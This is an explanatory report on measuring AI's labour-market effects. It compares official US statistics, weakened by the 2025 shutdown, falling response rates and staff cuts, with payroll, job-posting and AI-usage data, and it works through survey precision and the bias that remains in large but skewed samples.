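# Who supplies the data for monitoring AI's societal effects when public statistics fail

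## What does it take to track AI's effects on society?

Monitoring AI's effects on society means producing regular figures on how far AI has spread and on what changes at work, in business and in daily life as it spreads. Governments want these figures for decisions about training and unemployment support, and central banks need them to judge where wages and productivity are heading. Such figures usually come from statistical agencies. In the United States the main ones are the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the monthly jobs and inflation figures, and the Census Bureau, which surveys businesses. Their figures are official statistics, meaning that a government agency produces them under published methods and legal duties of confidentiality.

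Statistical agencies designed most of their surveys before generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code on request) reached ordinary offices, and interruptions and falling response rates have since weakened some of them. Payroll processors, job sites, payment companies and the AI companies themselves now publish figures from their own data or let researchers do so. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026) collected estimates of the share of US businesses using AI in 2025, which ranged from 9% to 78%. The low figure comes from a Census Bureau survey that asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. The high figure comes from a survey of executives that counted any AI-related technology, including robotics and autonomous vehicles. Both figures can be accurate because the surveys measured different things.

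### Exposure, adoption, intensity and effect

Much of the confusion in this field comes from failing to distinguish four quantities. Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist, whether or not anyone uses it. Adoption is whether people or firms use AI at all. Intensity is how much they use it and for what. Effect is whatever changes as a result, such as hiring, pay, output or the quality of a service. Researchers do not yet use these words consistently, and Brookings warned in *Research on AI and the labor market* that findings may depend heavily on the definitions chosen.

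Exposure is the easiest of these to produce, since it needs no data on anyone's behaviour. Researchers typically take O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks occupations down into tasks, and rate each task by whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that qualify. A more elaborate version, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (August 2026), combines two such task ratings, a third score based on whether survey respondents thought AI applications were related to the abilities that jobs require, and two measures drawn from actual use of Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. It sorts 831 occupations into four groups from "low" to "very high". The bureau warns, among other things, that a category is not a forecast of employment, wages or productivity, or an estimate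 of the probability that anyone will adopt AI.

A customer-service office with 100 agents would rank near the top for exposure to AI. TechInformed reported that customer service representatives are among the 206 occupations in the highest BLS exposure group. Anthropic ranks them second, behind computer programmers, on its own measure, which combines what AI could do with what people and software ask Claude to do.

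Adoption can fall well short of what exposure scores predict. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 5,000 US adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Based on exposure alone, 61% of customer service representatives would be expected to use generative AI in their jobs, but only 30.1% said they did. Bick and colleagues suspect that standardised workflows and restrictions on confidential data hold many clerical workers back. Exposure also leaves much of the variation in adoption across occupations unexplained. The scores Bick and colleagues tested accounted for between 5% and 53% of it, depending on the score, and an exposure-only model in *Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) accounted for 14%.

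Customer service workers rank second on Anthropic's measure, although fewer than a third of them report using AI. This is probably partly because Anthropic counts customer-service tasks in requests that other companies' software sends to Claude automatically. A chatbot that deals with customers directly adds to that traffic even if no human agent has used AI. The survey also misses AI features that workers use without recognising them as AI.

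The best illustration of intensity is an experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, analysed in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026). For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave 2,895 randomly chosen customer-service agents an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a possible solution, while 3,045 others worked without it. Every agent in the first group had access and about 82% used a suggestion at least once, but they used suggestions in only 21.5% of their chats. A manager could therefore truthfully report the office's "AI use" as 100%, 82% or 21.5%, depending on the measure.

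National survey estimates of AI use also depend on how often someone must use it to count as a user. In a Gallup survey of more than 22,000 US workers in autumn 2025, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), 12% used AI daily at work, roughly a quarter did so at least a few times a week, and nearly half at least a few times a year. The share of workers who use AI can also change separately from how much time they spend with it. Bick and colleagues found that the share using generative AI on the job had risen to 45% by May 2026, while those users' average weekly hours with it had stayed flat since late 2024.

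Someone who knew only that an office "uses AI" could not have predicted the effects found in two studies of customer support. At Alibaba, access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1% and raised customers' ratings slightly, but customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before. The agents with the best earlier ratings did worse. By contrast, *Generative AI at Work*, a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, found that AI assistance raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. The two studies used different outcome measures, and the work also differed. Alibaba's agents handled short exchanges about refunds and deliveries, while the agents in the other study handled longer technical problems. Both studies tested tools much weaker than today's.

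Neither result would show whether the office will end up with fewer agents, since it might cut staff or just answer more customers. US employment of customer service representatives was 130,180 lower in May 2025 than a year earlier, a fall of 4.8%, according to BLS data reported in the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. Two problems make it hard to read this fall as an effect of AI. The survey behind the figures pools three years of employers' answers, and *Longitudinal data from the Occupational Employment Statistics survey*, a BLS article, cautions that the survey's published estimates "are not designed for making comparisons over time". Employment figures also record changes but not their causes, as Yank-Jacobs (2026) explains in *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?*.

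Researchers usually try to identify the cause by comparing more exposed occupations with less exposed ones. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, did this with records from the payroll company ADP. They found no economy-wide displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less-exposed peers. Payroll records do not show who uses AI, so researchers have to use exposure as a proxy for adoption, and in customer service the two differ by a factor of two.

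Asking employers directly does not solve this problem. In the early 2000s the BLS asked firms why they had carried out mass layoffs, and from 2004 to 2011 the firms attributed an average of 11,000 job losses a year to work moving abroad. Later research linked imports from China to the loss of about 76,000 US manufacturing jobs a year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026) uses this comparison to argue that an employer can report its own decisions about AI, but much of AI's effect may come through competitors, customers and suppliers.

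### How the figures come about

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. The Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey that produces the US unemployment rate, draws this kind of sample. Because the chances are known, statisticians can scale the answers up to the whole country and estimate the likely error, provided enough people respond.

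Bick and colleagues could not afford anything like that. They recruited respondents from a commercial online panel of about 15 million people who had signed themselves up, so nobody knows how likely a given American is to end up in the survey. To compensate, they gave more weight to under-represented groups until the sample matched the CPS on age, education, occupation and other traits. People who join online panels may still be keener on AI than other people, but the survey's estimate of ChatGPT use is reassuringly close to one from a survey that picked home addresses at random.

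Administrative data are records kept for another purpose, such as tax or payroll, that statisticians reuse. US law requires nearly all employers to file unemployment insurance tax reports, which together give an almost complete count of jobs. ADP's payroll files are administrative data too, but they cover only ADP's customers.

Benchmarking means adjusting a quick or partial measure to agree with a fuller count. Each month the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a sample of employers how many people are on their payrolls, and it publishes an estimate less than a month later. Once a year it corrects the series against employers' tax filings, which arrive later but leave out far fewer employers. If the survey had put employment 1% too high, this correction would reveal the error. AI use has no equivalent of the tax filings, so a survey of AI users can drift for years without anyone being able to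 prove it.

A usage log is an AI company's record of what users asked its systems and what the systems answered. It gives more detail than any questionnaire could, but it covers only that company's users and usually omits their occupations. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, report that computing and mathematical occupations account for 32% of conversations on the consumer version of Claude but 3.4% of US employment. Collecting more conversations from the same users makes estimates more precise but does not make them representative of US workers.

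### The suppliers

Of the companies in the table below, Lightcast collects online job ads and Revelio collects career profiles. Ramp manages business expenses, so it can see which of its clients pay for AI. The last column shows what each supplier's data is most useful for measuring.

| Supplier | Can observe | Cannot observe | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical agencies (BLS, Census Bureau) | Jobs, pay and unemployment nationwide; whether firms report using AI | Small groups, such as young programmers, month by month; why a job disappeared | Adoption by firms, effect |
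| Payroll firms (ADP) | Employment of millions of workers, by age and occupation | Who uses AI; employers that are not clients; most freelancers | Effect |
| Job sites and profile firms (Lightcast, Revelio, Indeed, LinkedIn) | Vacancies, skills in demand, career moves | Hiring that leaves no trace online; much lower-skilled work | Effect on hiring |
| Payment companies (Ramp) | Which clients buy AI services | Free tools; what staff do with paid ones | Adoption by firms |
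| AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft) | What their users ask for, task by task | Non-users; rivals' users; what happens after the chat | Intensity |
| Pollsters (Gallup, Pew) | Reported use, frequency and attitudes | AI use that people do not notice; fine occupational detail | Adoption, intensity |
| Academics | Whatever they design a survey or trial to ask | Large populations over long periods; firms that refuse access | Any of the four, on a small scale |

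### Six tests for a monitoring source

Whether to rely on a supplier depends on more than what it can observe. Goldschlag reviews the strengths and weaknesses of each source, as does the American Economic Association's *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which summarizes a discussion among 40 economists and other experts. Most of their points fit into six tests, which the rest of this report applies to every supplier.

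1. Coverage: whom do the data include, and does anyone know who is missing? ADP handles pay for one in six US workers, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), which is a huge number of people and still not a cross-section. Gaps can also bias a whole literature. The American Economic Association summary points out that if firms which cut jobs after adopting AI seldom share their data, published studies will show less displacement than there really is.
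2. Timeliness: the Census Bureau's large Annual Business Survey asked in 2023 about AI use in 2020–2022, and the answers came out in autumn 2024. By then they described a world mostly without ChatGPT.
3. Comparability over time: a change in the figure should reflect a change in the world. In November 2025 the Census Bureau widened the AI question in its fortnightly business survey from producing goods and services to "any business function", and the share of firms using AI jumped from 10% to 17%.
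4. Continuity of supply: a company can stop publishing whenever the work no longer pays, as Goldschlag notes. Agencies have a firmer mandate, but they depend on budgets.
5. Openness to checking: could an outsider redo the calculation? Researchers can get access to confidential Census Bureau records in secure federal data centres. Data that a firm supplies to one research team can rarely pass to another.
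6. Independence: does the supplier gain or lose by the answer? Employers may credit AI with layoffs in order to look innovative, the Congressional Research Service observes, or play its role down to avoid opposition from staff. AI companies sell the product whose spread they report. Governments, for their part, like good jobs numbers.

No supplier in the table does well on all six, and combining them helps only to a limited extent because the newer sources depend on the official ones. Bick and colleagues weight their panel to match the CPS. Yin and Ogut correct the skew in usage logs with BLS employment shares. Anthropic also had to use the CPS to check whether unemployment had risen among the most exposed workers, and it found no systematic increase. If the official surveys become less precise, all of this work does too.

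## Where have public statistics fallen short?

Most US official statistics still come out on time. The BLS released the September 2026 jobs report on 2 October (PBS News, *Disappointing 29,000 jobs added in September as unemployment ticks up*, 2026) and scheduled October's report for the first week of November (Newsroom America, *BLS Sets November 2026 Release Schedule, Led by October Employment Situation*, 2026). In *2026 Midyear Update*, a review for the American Statistical Association, Pierson, Bowen and colleagues (2026) found that most of the 13 federal statistical agencies still publish their core figures, though sometimes with less detail for subgroups or local areas. Johnson (2026) notes in *Threats to Headline Economic Statistics* that the World Bank rates only a few national statistical systems above the American one, including those of Finland, Norway and Poland.

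Public statistics have failed in specific ways but have not collapsed. A government shutdown left a gap in the data for autumn 2025. Falling response rates and budget cuts have made several surveys less precise, and President Trump's dismissal of the BLS commissioner damaged trust in the agency. Probably the most important problem for tracking AI is an older one, which is that the surveys were not designed to connect a firm's use of AI with what happens to its workers.

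### The month without data

A lapse in funding closed much of the federal government from 1 October to 12 November 2025. The Census Bureau, which runs the monthly household survey (the CPS) for the BLS, did not conduct the October survey, so the United States has no unemployment rate for that month. This had never happened before, according to *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026). September's jobs report, which was ready to process when the shutdown began, came out on 20 November, almost seven weeks late.

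Whether October 2025 data could still be collected after the federal government shutdown depended largely on whether someone had kept a record. Employers could look up their October payrolls in November, but households would have had to remember whether they had looked for work in a particular week, and shops' October price tags were gone. The table combines the dates in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revised news release dates following the 2025 lapse in appropriations* with the account of lost prices in its *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*.

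| Statistic | Data for October 2025 | Revised release date |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate and other household survey figures | None | Cancelled |
| Payroll jobs | Complete, but late | 16 December, with November's figures |
| Job openings | Complete, but late | 9 December, with September's figures |
| Producer prices | Complete, but late | 14 January 2026, with November's figures |
| Consumer prices | A few indexes from non-survey sources; no overall index | Cancelled |
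| Household spending | None; collection also missed all of November | No October interviews to publish |

Missing prices matter for AI monitoring because economists need prices to adjust wages and output for inflation. To calculate November's index without October's prices, the BLS carried forward the last ones it had. These dated from September for most goods but from April for rents, because the agency visits each group of rented homes only every six months. If rents were rising by 0.3% a month, the rent index would record no increase for October and stay about 0.3% too low until April 2026, when the BLS surveyed the same homes again. The index would then jump by about 0.6% in one month.

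A forecast based on recent trends would probably have come closer. The BLS rejected that option partly because its computer systems could not handle a new method in time, and partly because an improvised adjustment "could have been perceived as manipulating the data unscientifically". Its commissioner had just lost her job over an accusation of that kind, so the agency had good reason to follow its written procedure. EconoTimes' *U.S. Shutdown Leaves Gaps in October 2026 Inflation Comparisons* (2026) reports that the BLS planned to omit 12-month changes for October 2026 wherever an index had no value for October 2025. Under that rule, overall inflation has no annual rate for October 2026.

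The household survey recovered faster, but its response rate fell to 64.0% in November 2025, the lowest in the series, compared with an average of 68.4% over the previous 12 months. Twice as many households as usual were taking part for the first time, and first interviews take longer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* reports that a change in the unemployment rate had to reach 0.26 percentage points to be statistically significant in November, up from 0.21 points in September. About half of that increase arose because the comparison now spanned two months, and the rest came from fewer replies and a change in weighting. By December the effect of the weighting change was negligible.

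Other losses are permanent. The BLS could not produce quarterly household estimates for the end of 2025, and its annual averages for that year use only 11 months of data. The shutdown also left gaps for researchers who follow individuals through the survey to see, for instance, whether a programmer who loses a job finds another. Households take part for four months, leave for eight and return for four. This rotation continued through the shutdown, so some households are missing their October answers, as *A Missing Piece* describes.

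Funding lapsed again early in 2026, with much milder effects. The BLS suspended data collection, processing and publication, according to Bloomberg Government's *BLS Says It Will Delay January Jobs Report Due to Shutdown* (2026), but the partial shutdown ended on 3 February. The January jobs report came out on 11 February instead of the 6th and the consumer price index was delayed by two days, following the revised schedule reported in Bloomberg Government's *January US Jobs Report Rescheduled for Feb. 11, BLS Says* (2026).

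### Fewer replies, fewer staff

Response rates were falling long before the shutdown. In the 2000s, most household surveys got answers from 70–80% of the people they approached. The monthly payroll survey of employers now has a response rate of about 40%, according to Johnson.

A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who don't answer differ from those who do, and the same difference causes more bias when fewer people answer. In a hypothetical country with 5% unemployment, a survey answered by 65% of people with jobs and 60% of the unemployed would find 4.6% unemployment. If the response rates fell to 20% and 15%, still five points apart, it would find 3.8%. Statisticians can reweight the answers by age or region, but they cannot reweight by unemployment, because that is what they are trying to measure.

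Britain came close to the second case. The response rate of its Labour Force Survey fell below 20% after the pandemic, and the Office for National Statistics concluded that the people who still answered differed too much from those who did not. Johnson recounts that the office suspended the standard figures from October 2023 to January 2024 and published experimental estimates based on administrative records instead. Survey-based estimates returned in February 2024, labelled as still in development, and in 2025 the office was still preparing a replacement survey. For a time, Britain could not state its unemployment rate with confidence, even though it is a rich country with a respected statistical office. The American household survey is far from that point, with a response rate of 64%. The American payroll survey has a lower response rate, but the BLS can correct it every year against employers'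 tax filings, whereas Britain had no comparable count of the unemployed.

Keeping response rates up costs money, because interviewers have to call back or visit in person. The BLS budget was $704 million in the 2025 fiscal year. That was slightly more than the year before, but 14.2% less than in 2009 after inflation, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025). Staff numbers have fallen faster. Pierson and colleagues count 2,321 BLS employees at the end of the 2024 fiscal year and 1,846 on 1 July 2026, a loss of a fifth in less than two years. The Census Bureau, which conducts both the household survey and the business survey on AI use, lost 19%. Both agencies have started hiring again, but Mutikani reports that most of the advertised BLS jobs were entry-level, while more than a third of the agency's senior positions were vacant at the start of 2026.

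The BLS has cut its output to save money. In 2025 it suspended collection for about 15% of its consumer price sample in 72 areas, having already stopped collection in some others, and ended about 350 producer price indexes. Two other cuts bear more directly on AI. The American Statistical Association reports that the bureau suspended researchers' access to its confidential records in the federal research data centres and slowed a redesign of the Current Population Survey meant to improve response. Budget cuts are unlikely to help response rates, but more money would not necessarily have stopped their decline. The Economic Policy Institute's *Consequences of austerity* acknowledges that the decline began before the latest cuts.

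The public notices revisions more than response rates. As late replies come in, the BLS revises its first estimate of each month's payroll jobs twice. On 1 August 2025 it reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump nominates senior economist as next Bureau of Labor Statistics chief*. The revisions it published on 7 August 2026, to that year's May and June figures, were the largest since August 2025.

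The revision of 258,000 jobs is less than 0.2% of the roughly 160 million payroll jobs, but it is large relative to the monthly change, which is what users of the report care about. It lowered the estimates for the two months by an average of 129,000 each, at a time when the economy was adding 73,000 jobs a month. If AI were removing 20,000 jobs a month across the country, nobody could detect that in the headline number on the day of release, or for some time afterwards. This reflects the limits of a fast estimate and is not evidence of manipulation. Revisions let the bureau include employers who answered late, whom it would otherwise be ignoring.

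### The dismissal of Erika McEntarfer

Hours after the August 2025 report was released, President Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, who was in the second year of a four-year term, saying that the report included "rigged" numbers, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. Trump offered no evidence for this, and none has turned up since. Mutikani notes that the bureau went on to report job losses in several months of 2025 and 2026 and a jump in inflation, which one would not expect from an agency skewing its figures to please the White House.

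Gregory Mankiw, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under George W. Bush, and Cecilia Rouse, who did so under Joe Biden, objected to the BLS firing. In a joint warning excerpted in FlowingData's *Former economic chairs on the BLS firing* (2025), they wrote that leaders need data to be as accurate as possible. Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, as the successor. He withdrew that nomination after some Republicans opposed it and later chose Brett Matsumoto, an inflation specialist who had joined the BLS in 2015.

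In June 2026 Matsumoto contradicted the president who had nominated him, telling senators he did not believe the bureau had fabricated data, the Miami Herald reported. The Senate confirmed him and dozens of other nominees in a single 51–47 vote on 7 August, and he took office four days later, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Brett Matsumoto, Commissioner*. Erica Groshen, who ran the bureau from 2013 to 2017, called him the kind of commissioner it had had in the past. The July jobs report, released a few hours before the vote, contained large downward revisions, but this time the head of the bureau kept his job.

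*The Value of Reliable Statistics*, by Nicholas Bloom, Groshen, Duncan Hobbs and Michael Strain, is the one attempt to estimate the economic cost of the episode. It treats the firing as a natural experiment and examines what happened to economic uncertainty afterwards. According to a summary in the Technology Policy Institute's *BLS Data, School Phone Bans, and AI's Effects on Labor Markets* (2026), the four economists estimate a near-term drag on growth and job creation of about $20 billion, and benefits from reliable statistics of about $25 for each dollar of the BLS budget. These estimates deserve some caution because the firing came on the same day as a very weak jobs report, which would have unsettled investors by itself, and because Groshen used to run the BLS. But even a fifth of the estimated benefit would be about $5 for each dollar of the bureau's budget.

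Doubts about the BLS have continued since Matsumoto's arrival. In August 2026 the acting Labor Secretary, Keith Sonderling, whose department includes the BLS, said that "a lot of people don't trust BLS anymore". Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* reports that he blamed a large downward revision to job growth under Biden and promised to be more open about how revisions work. He did not mention the firing as a cause. The revision and the firing may both have reduced trust, and the published evidence does not separate their effects.

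Groshen's remaining fear is that the administration will apply a new employment category, Schedule Policy/Career, to statisticians. The category makes it easier to fire career officials whose work influences policy. Pierson and colleagues report that it already covers statisticians at the Office of Management and Budget, which coordinates the federal statistical agencies. Heidi Shierholz, a former chief economist at the Labor Department, expects that whistleblowers would expose outright falsification. She told Bloomberg Tax, in *Trump's BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses*, that lost trust and withheld resources might do more lasting damage. That seems right, partly because these surveys depend on people's willingness to answer them.

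### Questions the surveys do not connect

Even with full funding, a full staff and an 80% response rate, the BLS would still struggle to measure what AI is doing to jobs. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, reviewed the federal sources one by one for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation, and concluded that they cannot yet show conclusively whether or how AI is changing the US labour market.

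A hypothetical law firm illustrates the problem. It buys an AI system to review documents, and over the next year it stops replacing paralegals who leave.

In its fortnightly Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), the Census Bureau asks a sample of firms whether they use AI. Firms answer "yes" however much they use it, even if one partner only occasionally asks a chatbot for a summary. The larger Annual Business Survey has included more detailed questions, but they change from one edition to the next. The 2023 edition included a question about whether new technology had changed the number or skills of a firm's workers, but it did not separate kinds of AI and automation, so a "yes" could not be traced to any one of them.

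The firm's shrinking staff would show up four to six months later in a Census Bureau database called Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics. The bureau builds it from the wage records that employers send to their states each quarter, and it follows individual workers from employer to employer. But it records a worker's industry and not their occupation, so the loss of a paralegal looks the same as the loss of a receptionist. The BLS payroll and job openings surveys don't record occupations either. The BLS's large occupational survey counts paralegals once a year, but it doesn't record which employers use AI.

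The Census Bureau has firms' answers about whether they use AI, and it also has their wage records. Beech found that it does not link the two, so the federal government cannot connect a firm's use of AI with what happens to its workers. Matching the records would be the obvious remedy.

Other sources also miss the paralegals. Unemployment insurance claims are reported weekly, but nobody files a claim for a job that a firm never advertised, and in some years most unemployed people have not applied for benefits. The law requiring larger employers to give notice of mass layoffs does not cover jobs lost through attrition, and the notices go to state and local governments without being collected in a federal database. Freelance paralegals who lose the firm's business appear in hardly any of these sources, though tax records cover them after a delay of a year or more.

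Exposure scores share this weakness because researchers build most of them on O*NET's task lists. Beech reports that O*NET has an average of only 71 observations per occupation and that some of its information dates from 2006. Researchers can therefore end up scoring a job's exposure to modern AI from an outdated description of the job.

People who use public statistics already know about these shortcomings. In September 2025, 40 economists wrote to the Labor Secretary asking for "granular and timely" figures on AI and employment, according to HR Brew's *Economists call for more DOL data on AI's impact*. One signatory, Erik Brynjolfsson, whose study of young workers used ADP's payroll records, described private data as "not fully representative" and as a complement to government figures. A year later, Sonderling told Axios that "the government does not have the data".

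### Why a healthy survey would still miss early effects

The Current Population Survey (CPS) is the only monthly federal source that records occupation, age and employment together. But like any general household survey, it reaches few people in narrow groups such as programmers in their early twenties, which makes employment problems among them hard to detect.

If a hypothetical survey found 150 young programmers in one month, another random sample from the same month would find a slightly different number by chance. The standard error measures how much the count typically varies this way. For a small group in a large sample, it is roughly the square root of the count, which here is about 12, or 8% of the group.

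A change involves two counts, each with its own luck. If the samples are independent, the errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(8.2² + 8.2²) ≈ 11.5%

If employment among young programmers fell by 16%, a serious loss for them, the survey would include 126 of them instead of 150. That fall is only 1.4 times the standard error, and statisticians normally want about twice the standard error before they rule out chance. The fall would have to exceed 19% to pass the 90% confidence test that the BLS applies to its own figures, and about 23% to pass the more common 95% test. The 19% gap that Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found in ADP's records would not pass the 95% test in a group this small.

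This calculation ignores the survey's design, which can both reduce and add noise. The CPS keeps three-quarters of its sample from one month to the next, and asking the same people twice makes the estimated monthly change less noisy than the formula implies. Weighting the answers to make up for people who did not reply generally adds noise. Analysts can also pool several months to reduce noise, but this delays the answer and helps less than pooling separate samples would, because many of the respondents are the same people.

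Enlarging the sample improves precision only slowly. For a 16% fall to reach the 95% threshold, the survey would need about 300 young programmers in each of the two samples. For a 5% fall, which is closer to what an early warning would have to detect, it would need about 3,000 in each. To reach that many, a general household survey would have to be 20 times as large.

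## How well do payroll and job-posting data replace official figures?

Private companies already hold more records than a household survey 20 times the present size would collect, and Congress is unlikely to pay for such a survey. ADP, the largest US payroll processor, handles pay for about 26 million workers. Revelio Labs has more than 100 million US career profiles. Both publish monthly estimates of job growth and provided figures during the 2025 shutdown, when the BLS could not. Their estimates follow the official trend fairly well but can be far off in any one month.

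### How a company's records become a national estimate

The payroll processor ADP knows how many people its clients paid each month, but those clients are not representative of American employers. The Richmond Fed's *Monthly Job Reports*, a March 2026 brief by Chen Yeh, explains that ADP reweights its records to match the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, the BLS's count of jobs from employers' unemployment insurance filings. If restaurants provided 10% of private jobs nationally but only 5% of ADP's, each restaurant job in ADP's files would count double. Yeh notes that it is not completely clear how ADP constructs its weights. ADP also benchmarks its series to the same census once a year, according to the Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data*, a February 2026 brief by Claudia Macaluso.

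ADP and the official BLS payroll survey cover similar shares of the workforce. ADP's records include about a fifth of private employment, and the BLS survey covers employers with about 26% of all payroll jobs. The BLS selects employers at random within groups defined by state, industry and size, whereas ADP's data covers only employers that chose to become clients. Falling response rates have reduced the advantage of random selection, because the employers that still respond are also partly self-selected.

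Another problem with payroll data is that a payroll firm's clients come and go. If an employer switches from ADP to a rival, its workers disappear from ADP's records even though nobody has lost a job. A new business appears in the records only once it signs up.

Revelio collects public profiles from professional networking sites, along with job ads, employee reviews and employers' legally required notices of mass layoffs. Machine-learning models then assign each person a standard job title and employer. According to Macaluso, this covers about two-thirds of employed people, far more than any survey. But a profile changes only when its owner updates it, and people without a profile are missing.

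Job ads measure employment less directly than payroll data do. LinkUp estimates job growth from vacancies on employers' own websites, so its data skews towards large firms. Indeed publishes an index of the ads on its site relative to February 2020, which tracks demand for workers rather than the number of jobs.

Even the number of vacancies depends on the source. Macaluso compared the official survey of job openings with records from a large job-search site, covering more than 130 million applications. The site includes jobs that could not start within 30 days, which the BLS leaves out, but Macaluso could see only ads that had attracted at least one application. The site's records also can't distinguish jobseekers who switch to a competitor from those who stop searching. The site changes its software as recruiting changes, so its figures for 2020 and 2025 are not entirely comparable.

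Other suppliers specialise in small firms. Gusto runs payroll for more than 400,000 small businesses and launched a monthly jobs report during the shutdown. Intuit, which sells accounting software, estimates employment at firms with fewer than ten workers. Yeh added up Intuit's monthly changes from 2015 and compared the result with a fuller official count. The two agreed almost perfectly until 2017, but by 2023 Intuit's implied total was off by about 680,000 jobs, or 4.8%, largely because it had missed much of the surge in small-business employment around the end of the pandemic.

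The Intuit comparison was possible only because an official count existed. Macaluso notes that many private estimates also use BLS data for weights and benchmarks, so they lose that reference when official data stop. A six-week shutdown does little harm in this respect because ADP can keep using its existing weights. But if the official count stopped for several years, ADP could not tell whether its clients still resembled other employers.

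### How closely the estimates match

Yeh compared three private estimates of the monthly change in private employment with the BLS figures for 2022–25.

| Agreement with the BLS | ADP | Revelio | LinkUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of monthly changes | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Months with the same direction | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| Months within 50% of the BLS figure | 65% | 46% | about 50% |
| Months within 25% | 46% | 23% | about 30% |
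| Months within 10% | 17% | 4% | about 10% |

The high scores for direction are weak evidence of accuracy, because employment was growing for nearly all of this period and a company that reported growth every month without looking at any data would also have scored well. LinkUp has the best score for direction but the worst correlation. Growth slowed in the second half of 2025, and in three of those six months ADP reported losses when the BLS reported gains.

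The percentage bands, by contrast, are too harsh when job growth is close to zero. In October 2025 the BLS estimated a gain of 1,000 private jobs and ADP a gain of 47,000. The ratio is huge, but a difference of 46,000 jobs is small in a workforce of this size. ADP did fail in October 2024, when it estimated a gain of 221,000 jobs and the BLS a loss of 1,000. The worst case was April 2020, when the BLS recorded 19.6 million lost jobs and ADP 6.1 million.

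A longer comparison gives a similar picture. The Economic Policy Institute's *Payroll employment predicted from ADP tracks actual payroll employment* fits a straight line through the monthly changes since April 2010, in thousands of jobs:

BLS change = 1.459 × ADP change − 67.02

ADP's figures account for 58% of the variation in the official ones (an R-squared of 0.58), but the typical error is still √(1 − 0.58), or about 65%, of what it would be if the forecaster ignored ADP and guessed the average every time. The regression also includes the spring of 2020, when employment changed by millions within a few months. Those months influence the fitted line far more than a hundred ordinary ones, so 0.58 is probably a poor guide to how closely ADP tracks the official figures in a normal month.

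Averaging over three months removes some of the noise, and the institute's predictions for late 2023 are within a few thousand jobs of the BLS figures in some months, but at other times the gap persists. For the three months to May 2023, the prediction from ADP data was an average loss of 3,000 jobs a month, while the BLS reported a gain of 127,000. For the three months to October 2024, the prediction was 142,000 too high. The institute's chart predates the official figures for September 2025, so it leaves out later BLS revisions, which may have narrowed or widened the gap.

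ADP reported that the economy had lost 32,000 jobs in September 2025, while Revelio reported a gain of 60,000. Because of the shutdown, users had no official figure to settle the disagreement until the BLS published its estimate on 20 November. In the meantime, people could cite a respectable source to argue either that the labour market was shrinking or that it was growing.

The ADP and BLS figures also differed for November 2026, the most recent month. ADP reported on 2 December that private employers had added 76,000 jobs (Kazin, 2026, *Private sector added 76,000 jobs in November, below expectations, ADP says*). Two days later the BLS reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000 (Scripps News, 2026, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*). The official total includes government jobs and ADP's does not, so cuts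 in government could explain part of the difference. The BLS will also revise its number. ADP revises its figures too. It first put October's growth at 86,000 (Kazin, *Private sector added 86,000 jobs in October, above expectations, ADP says*) and lowered it to 67,000 a month later.

Private firms cannot produce an unemployment rate, because that requires separating the unemployed, who are looking for work, from people outside the labour force, who have no job and are not looking for one. ADP's data cover people on a payroll, and Indeed's cover people who use its site, so neither firm can identify the second group. In October 2025, private data could therefore replace the missing payroll figure, though imperfectly, but nothing could replace the missing household survey.

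Payroll records are probably more useful alongside official data than as a replacement for them. Macaluso cites research by Cajner, Crane and colleagues showing that combining ADP and BLS data measures employment more accurately in real time. The BLS figure is an estimate with its own errors, and two sources that err for different reasons can partly correct each other.

### Why size does not cure a skewed sample

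It seems odd that records on 26 million people can miss so badly. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng explained why in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018), with an identity that holds for any dataset covering part of a population:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the average in the data minus the true average. The symbol f stands for the share of the population that the data cover, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, or how much it varies from person to person, and ρ is the correlation between being in the data and the outcome. If people with higher pay were more likely to work for ADP's clients, ρ for pay would be positive and ADP's average would be too high.

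If a company's records cover 20% of workers and ρ is 0.05, a correlation too weak to notice on a chart, the square root is √(0.8/0.2) = 2 and the error is 0.05 × 2 × σ = 0.1σ. A simple random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n, which equals 0.1σ when n is 100, so the 26 million records would be about as accurate as a random sample of 100 people. For a yes-or-no question on which the country split evenly, σ would be 0.5 and the records would be wrong by five percentage points.

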